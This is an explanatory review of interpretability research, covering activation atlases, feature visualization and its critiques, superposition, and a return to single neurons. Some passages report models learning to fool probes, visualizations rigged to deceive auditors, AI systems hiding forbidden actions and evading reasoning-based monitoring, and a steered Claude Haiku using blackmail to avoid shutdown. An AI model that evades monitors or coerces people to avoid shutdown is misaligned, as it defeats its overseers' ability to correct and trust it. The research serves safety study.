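Two groups reproduce this table exactly. An "ear" group mixes the channels as (2, 1, 0) and has strengths 2, 1 and 0 at the three positions. A "grass" group mixes them as (0, 0, 3) and has strengths 0, 0 and 1. If the fur activation at the tip of the ear were 2 instead of 1, two groups could only approximate the table, and the user would not see the difference. In a layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels, six groups would replace 100,352 activations with 4,248 numbers, so the approximation usually loses some information.

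The ban on negative numbers suits GoogLeNet, whose activations are never negative. Because of the ban, groups can add to one another but cannot cancel out. This makes the fit less efficient, but Olah and Satyanarayan found the resulting groups more independent and more meaningful. The groups are specific to one photograph, so the code has to compute new ones for each photograph.

Users can also choose whether to factorize the activations, which summarizes what the network detected, or the credits, which summarizes what caused the classification. A summary of the activations may leave out a weak activation even though it can have a large effect on the classification. *FACE* (2025) addresses this by making the factorization preserve the classifier's predictions as well as its activations. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) uses a related factorization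 to find groups of neurons in language models.

The article also proposes a grammar for designing these interfaces. A designer chooses which layers to show, how to divide them (by neuron, position, channel or group), what to display about each part, and whether to use pictures or ordinary charts.

### Trust, and the danger of training against an interface

Olah and Satyanarayan called their interfaces speculative and devoted a section to whether people should trust them. Besides attribution, their main concern was whether a neuron keeps the same meaning from one image to the next. Many of GoogLeNet's neurons seemed to, but some were polysemantic, and adversarial examples can fool individual detectors as well as whole networks. They argued that a detector can be useful without being flawless. They also wanted interfaces that don't mislead users, but the article doesn't include the user experiments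 needed to test this.

Trust becomes more important if people use these tools to train models. The article suggests that people could give feedback on how a model reaches its decisions, so that it learns to make the right ones for the right reasons. This could help with discrimination, for example, which may be too subtle to notice in individual answers. But it would also optimize the model to look right in the interface, which Olah and Satyanarayan warned could lead to "the model fooling us". Suppose engineers penalize a hiring model whenever its gender detector fires. The model might stop using gender, or it might carry the same information in a mixture of channels that nobody is watching.

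Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested this on a small language model, running each experiment only once. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to recognize toxic responses. They then trained the model to prefer the responses the probe rated least toxic, and the share of toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%. A new probe trained afterwards could still distinguish toxic from harmless responses, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Wehner and Fritz instead used the probe's gradient to change the model directly, the probe became slightly less accurate, but new probes regained most of the lost accuracy.

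In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire used probes to reward a language model for retracting or correcting its false claims. They ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not earn rewards by disguising its own activations, though it could still have learned to write text that misled the probes. The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer errors unaided, and most of the rest came from inserting corrections as it wrote. Prasad and colleagues found that learning the task was easier for the model than evading the probes, but thought more training might change this.

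Researchers disagree about whether to pursue this kind of training. Neel Nanda argues in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026) that the risks are an empirical question and that researchers should study them. Critics who replied to the post want to keep interpretability as an independent test. If developers train against a detector and it stops finding bad behaviour, they can't tell whether the behaviour has gone or the detector now misses it. Nanda worries most about repeatedly retraining the probe during training, which may push the model towards representations that no probe can read.

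### Mapping a layer

A grid of pictures describes only one photograph, and comparing thousands of grids would be impractical. *Activation Atlas* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), published a year to the day after *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, introduced a way to show a whole layer at once. Carter wrote most of the article and ran most of the experiments. Zan Armstrong helped with the interactive diagrams and the writing, and Schubert analysed the tests described below. Johnson helped inspire the original idea, and Olah, by then at OpenAI, contributed to the technical work and the text.

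To make an atlas of one layer of GoogLeNet, they took the following steps:

1. They ran one million random photographs from the ImageNet training set through the network as far as that layer.
2. From each photograph they kept the activation vector at one random position, avoiding the edges.
3. They placed the vectors on a flat map with UMAP, a dimensionality reduction method similar to t-SNE.
4. They drew a grid over the map and averaged the vectors in each cell.
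5. They used feature visualization to make a picture of each average, and labelled it with the class it most supported.

The usual way to picture a direction *v* is to maximize the dot product h · v, where *h* is the activation vector that the image produces. But a long vector can have a large dot product even when it points well away from *v*. Carter and colleagues therefore multiplied the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and maximized

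(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ.

With n = 1 and *v* = (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) has a dot product of 3 with *v*, and (2.5, 0) has a dot product of 2.5. Under the new objective, (3, 4) scores 3²/5 = 1.8, while (2.5, 0), which points exactly along *v*, still scores 2.5. The optimization now favors an image that matches the mixture of channels over one that just activates them strongly.

In the atlas of mixed4c, a layer near the middle of the network, animal heads appear in one corner. Below them are fur, then legs, then bare ground, which blends into beaches and water. Other regions show text, people and fruit. Comparing atlases of several layers shows how features combine. For instance, sand and water are separate in mixed4c but appear together in a single picture in a later layer.

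Each picture shows the average of the vectors in a cell, so it can blend two things that the network never detects together. If half the vectors are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), for example, their average is (0.5, 0.5), and perhaps no photograph produces that mixture. Carter and colleagues warned that a badly chosen cell size can hide important features in the averages. They also tried grouping the vectors with standard clustering algorithms, which would keep the averages closer to real activations, but judged the resulting pictures harder to interpret.

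### Testing what the map revealed

An atlas can also cover a single class, using only the vectors that contribute to that class. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019) includes an atlas for "red fox" that shows pointy ears, white snouts surrounded by red fur, and wooded or snowy backgrounds. To compare two classes, the researchers placed each picture further left or right depending on which class it supported more.

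In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark side unexpectedly looked partly like a baseball, and the class it supported most was "baseball". The researchers suspected that the network used one detector for both the red stitching on a ball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the top label changed to "great white shark". When they made the ball larger, the label became "baseball".

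They found two similar cases. Something like a steam locomotive supported "scuba diver" over "snorkel", apparently because it resembled a metal air tank, and noodles supported "wok" over "frying pan". Olah and Schubert pointed out in OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* that the noodles are a different kind of error. Noodles don't look like a wok, but they probably appeared more often with woks than with frying pans in the training photographs.

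One altered photograph is weak evidence, so Schubert tested ten patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about two-fifths of the photographs. The rate rose to about half when the researchers could choose the best patch size and the best of the four corners. A patch might also work just by covering part of the whale, so they compared each one with a patch of random noise. Success varied widely between patches. According to OpenAI, the noodle patch succeeded 45% of the time, and some others succeeded as often as 93% of the time.

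The test confirms that people can use an atlas to predict mistakes they would not otherwise have looked for, but it doesn't confirm every detail of the explanation. Checking that the stitching is what matters would require trying a ball without any.

Carter and colleagues tested their patches on only one network, and not every pair of classes revealed a weakness. Their patches were also far less reliable than adversarial patches, which a computer optimizes to fool a network. They suggested that a more systematic search would find more patches like theirs, and Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) later automated such a search in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their program searched about 265,000 images and found working patches for all nine attacks of this kind that they knew of, including three from *Activation Atlas*. It also found hundreds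 of new ones, mostly between similar classes. When they tried to make clothing look like traffic objects, only one patch in 1,000 worked on at least half of the photographs.

An atlas can show only what occurs in the sampled photographs, and changing the UMAP or grid settings can change the map. Similar features land in unrelated places on the maps of two layers, so readers can't easily follow a feature from one layer to the next. Atlases of two slightly different networks are just as hard to compare, which Carter and colleagues considered a serious obstacle for researchers trying to improve a model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by training one shared list of features on several language models and then fitting each new model to it.

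## What later research tested, kept and dropped

Olah and his co-authors mostly judged by eye whether a synthetic picture explained a channel. Three years after *Feature Visualization*, a team at the University of Tübingen measured how much these pictures helped people.

### Pictures against photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people to predict the behaviour of GoogLeNet's channels. In each trial, participants saw two photographs, one that activated a channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. Participants also saw reference images as clues to what the channel detects. These were synthetic pictures made by the 2017 method in some trials and ImageNet photographs with extreme activations in others.

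In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% with photographs, while guessing would give 50%. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew this type of network did no better than laypeople. With a single reference image, the scores fell to 65% for synthetic pictures and 73% for photographs. Borowski and colleagues also compared channels hand-picked for their clear pictures with random ones, and found no significant difference.

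So the optimized pictures do carry information, but photographs, the simpler method that the 2017 article argued against, carried more. The test favours photographs in one respect, though, because a test on ordinary photographs can't show whether people found the real cause of a response, which is where optimization was supposed to help. If nearly every bird in ImageNet sits on a branch, for example, a participant who mistakes a bird channel for a branch channel will still pick the right photograph.

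Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the experiment to 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 online participants. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and two were trained on 400 million images instead of ImageNet's one million. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, even though a larger network has more neurons and so might not need to use one neuron for several things. Participants scored about 80% with photographs, and less with synthetic pictures, whichever network they were judging.

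Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by asking about photographs near the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the most extreme ones. Scores dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic pictures. Someone who can recognise what activates a unit most may therefore know little about how it responds to other images. The synthetic pictures may have done poorly partly because researchers had tuned the settings for generating them mainly for GoogLeNet, and the team had to adapt those settings to each of the other networks.

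### Pictures that have nothing to do with behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, went further and built networks whose pictures were false. In one example, they altered GoogLeNet so that a unit still responded to feathers in photographs, but feature visualization produced a picture of a donut. They added a small classifier that tells photographs from synthetic images, which is easy because optimization starts from noise and never arrives at anything like a photograph. The altered unit A then works roughly like this:

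B = max(0, D − *k*E)

C = max(0, F − *k*(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here D is the activation of a donut unit and F that of a feather unit. E is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and *k* is a large number, say 100. If a photograph gives D = 3 and F = 5, then B is 0 and C is 5, so A behaves like the feather unit. If a synthetic image gives the same D and F, then B is 3 and C is 0. The gradient then passes only through the donut unit, so the optimization produces an image of a donut.

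When Geirhos and colleagues altered every unit in the last layer like this, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the pictures show the Mona Lisa. Their second method needs no classifier, because synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. The team gave another network, ResNet-50, extra units that stay inactive until activations reach that level. All 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same picture, and accuracy didn't change.

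These tricks require access to the model. A company might use them to mislead a regulator, though Geirhos and colleagues didn't know whether that would ever be realistic. For ordinary research, it matters more whether an unaltered network also processes synthetic images differently from photographs. The team tested this by making synthetic images for the classes in GoogLeNet's last layer, where each unit's meaning is known, and comparing how these images and photographs activated earlier layers. A score of 1 meant the activations were as similar as those for two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant they were as similar as those for photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the synthetic images scored close to 0, so the activations for a synthetic image of a cat were about as similar to those for a photograph of a cat as the activations for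 a photograph of a pizza were.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. Some difference between how a network processes visualizations and photographs is expected, because a picture that isolates the cause of a response leaves out the lighting and backgrounds that photographs of a class share. But the middle layers are supposed to detect parts such as paws and wings, so a good visualization of a cat should contain paws and activate some of the same detectors as a photograph of one.

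They also proved that a unit's extremes guarantee very little about how it responds to other images. Suppose two units have activations between 0 and 1 and reach their highest and lowest values on the same two images. On nearly every other image, one unit could give 0.9 and the other 0.1. Someone who knows only the extremes can always guess 0.5 and be wrong by at most 0.5, and for neural networks in general no method can guarantee a smaller error. This proof concerns the worst case, and Borowski's participants did much better than chance, so real units are evidently more predictable than this, at least near their extremes.

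*Don't trust your eyes* gives practical advice close to that of Olah and his co-authors, who had recommended checking synthetic pictures against photographs from the dataset. Geirhos and colleagues would use synthetic pictures to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it. They add that photographs are not a complete safeguard, because someone who controls the model can manipulate which ones activate a unit most.

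Researchers who study language models have largely kept the practice of looking at real examples that activate a feature, and dropped the synthetic images. According to Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, the standard way to find out what a feature represents is to read the text snippets that activate it most strongly.

### From channels to circuits and directions

In March 2020, Olah, Nick Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues published *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits*, the first in a series of Distill articles that ran until April 2021. Three of the paper's six authors had worked on *Activation Atlas*. The group studied GoogLeNet again, this time also following the connections between channels. A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out a function. For example, if a channel for cars takes strong positive input from channels for windows and wheels, the weights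 suggest how the network assembles a car from its parts. Researchers can also use the weights to check how they have interpreted a channel's picture, since the channel's connections should make sense if the interpretation is correct.

The article also introduced superposition, which became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. The idea is that when a network has more features to represent than neurons, each feature gets its own direction, and unrelated features can share neurons if they rarely occur together.

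Two neurons can hold three features in this way if the features are arrows 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's arrow and replaces negative results with zero. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are present together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each feature appears at half strength. The scheme works well as long as features rarely occur together. But the first neuron helps represent all three features, so a picture of that neuron alone would be confusing.

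If networks work like this, researchers have to recover the arrows. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

*x* ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ,

where *d*ᵢ is a direction and *f*ᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most directions on any one input. This resembles the matrix factorization in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, but there the code computed new groups for each photograph, whereas an autoencoder learns one list for all inputs. The mathematics is similar, but the motive came from superposition.

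Early results on language models made it look hopeless to understand them through individual neurons. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that when Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small model in 2023, the median score was 0 out of 14. In the same year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

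Sparse autoencoders have had mixed success since then. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind researchers gave them lower priority in March 2025, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Anthropic has continued to use them, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them "a valuable tool" and presents a new variant.

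### The return to single neurons

In 2026 several researchers went back to studying individual neurons. Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, argued that he and Olah had misread their own evidence. *Zoom In* presented one example of superposition in GoogLeNet, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and described this as a way of storing the car for later layers to recover. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second such circuit. He also now says that the famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

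Cammarata blames GoogLeNet's messy late layers on its architecture and on weak tools. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, with ordinary architectural improvements. He judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, but didn't mix unrelated things.

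This is hard to reconcile with Zimmermann's experiments, in which units in more modern architectures were no easier to interpret. But Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units from many layers and scored outside participants' predictions, while Cammarata's figure covers one layer and rests on expert judgement with newer tools. Running Zimmermann's test on the retrained network, including the harder trials, would make the two results easier to compare.

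Cammarata's essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, also covers language models. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he and his colleagues counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activations separately. They estimated that about 90% of these sides had one main job and 7% had two related jobs. They did not yet understand 2% to 4%. The estimates depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks most neurons that still look polysemantic started with a single idea and expanded from it. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

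Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at how neurons affect a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both in text about a password-cracking program and in text about the Gospels. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John, but someone who looked only at the inputs would call it polysemantic. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. They tested their explanations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, which gives stronger evidence than matching descriptions to examples. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the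 fact.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, argue that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each piece of text, they found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised prediction error by only 2.9%.

According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. He may have in mind cases like the cat and car neuron. Even if a V shape explains its activity, one still has to look at other neurons to learn whether the network has detected a cat. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

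The descriptions may also hold only for some inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but noted that people wanted to reverse-engineer these models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may fail in those situations. In 2021, for example, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT, an earlier language model, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset.

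### Interactive essays and automated inspection

Distill paused publication in 2021. In December of that year, Olah, Neel Nanda, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and others at Anthropic started the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for research on the inner workings of language models. In their introduction, quoted in the forum post *transformer circuits*, they ask whether people can reverse-engineer such models and continue, "Inspired by the Distill Circuits Thread, we're going to try." They published the first paper with a set of explanatory videos.

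Some of the same people were also still involved, with Olah and Carter listed first on a note about the interpretability team's priorities in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The team asks readers to treat the short, unfinished results in these updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Later work also kept the interactive element. Anthropic's October *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents a tool that reads out the concepts a language model represents in its middle layers, and links to a demonstration that readers can try. Cammarata lets readers browse the retrained image network, and Tigges and colleagues published a "neuron atlas" with their article. The name resembles that of the 2019 activation atlas, which may or may not have inspired it.

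The inspection itself has changed more, because paying people to do it is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with their method would take more than 200,000 human responses and cost about $25,000. GoogLeNet is tiny by current standards, so Tigges and colleagues use AI agents to write descriptions of neurons, then test whether the descriptions predict when the neurons fire.

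Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner of Anthropic showed in May 2026 how much such descriptions can leave out. They asked a language model for the colour of grass and found two features that were active on the word "green" and had similar top examples. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature connected to later features for writing colours as computer codes. When they asked for the code for green and suppressed that feature, the model gave the code for blue.

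They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to affect the answer. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random ordering would average 0.5.

| Information given to Opus 4.7 | Score |
|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 0.457 |
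| Examples and the words each feature directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Examples and connections to later features | 0.381 |
| All of these | 0.355 |

With examples alone, the model was barely better than chance. Information about connections helped more than information about words, which fits the argument in *Zoom In* that a unit's connections are part of its meaning. But ten groups is a small sample, and even the best score is far from 0.

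### Is the effort worth it?

Hendrycks and Hiscott think that researchers have put too much into this line of work. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking every molecule. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could condense its behaviour into a paragraph that a person can follow. Any summary that short would leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They add that feature visualization, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders each caused excitement and then disappointed. Researchers at DeepMind took months to find a group of neurons involved in one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, and those neurons explained the behaviour less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

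Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. Researchers using it look for patterns of activity across many neurons and change them to control the model. The approach has more in common with the Distill articles than the two writers' argument implies, since Olah and his co-authors also visualized directions that combine many channels. The main difference is that Hendrycks and Hiscott don't think people need to understand the individual parts first.

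The forum post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* is blunter. It calls feature visualization pretty but asks whether it is useful or reliable, though its author admits that this remark is a feeling and not a real argument. The Tübingen experiments answer that question more precisely.

Two leading teams have since moved some way towards the critics. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their Google DeepMind group had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to the safety of advanced AI, with measurable tests of progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested) in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence on this decision.

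Lindsey (2026), at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team's main aim had long been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers now monitor models largely by reading their written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was representing internally at the time.

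In a small example of this kind of work from the May 2026 notes, Goel and colleagues studied several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave the model a fictional scenario in which it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Haiku normally identified the scenario as a test and refused to take part. Only one of the features had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. The model resorted to blackmail when the researchers strengthened that feature, but not when they strengthened the others.
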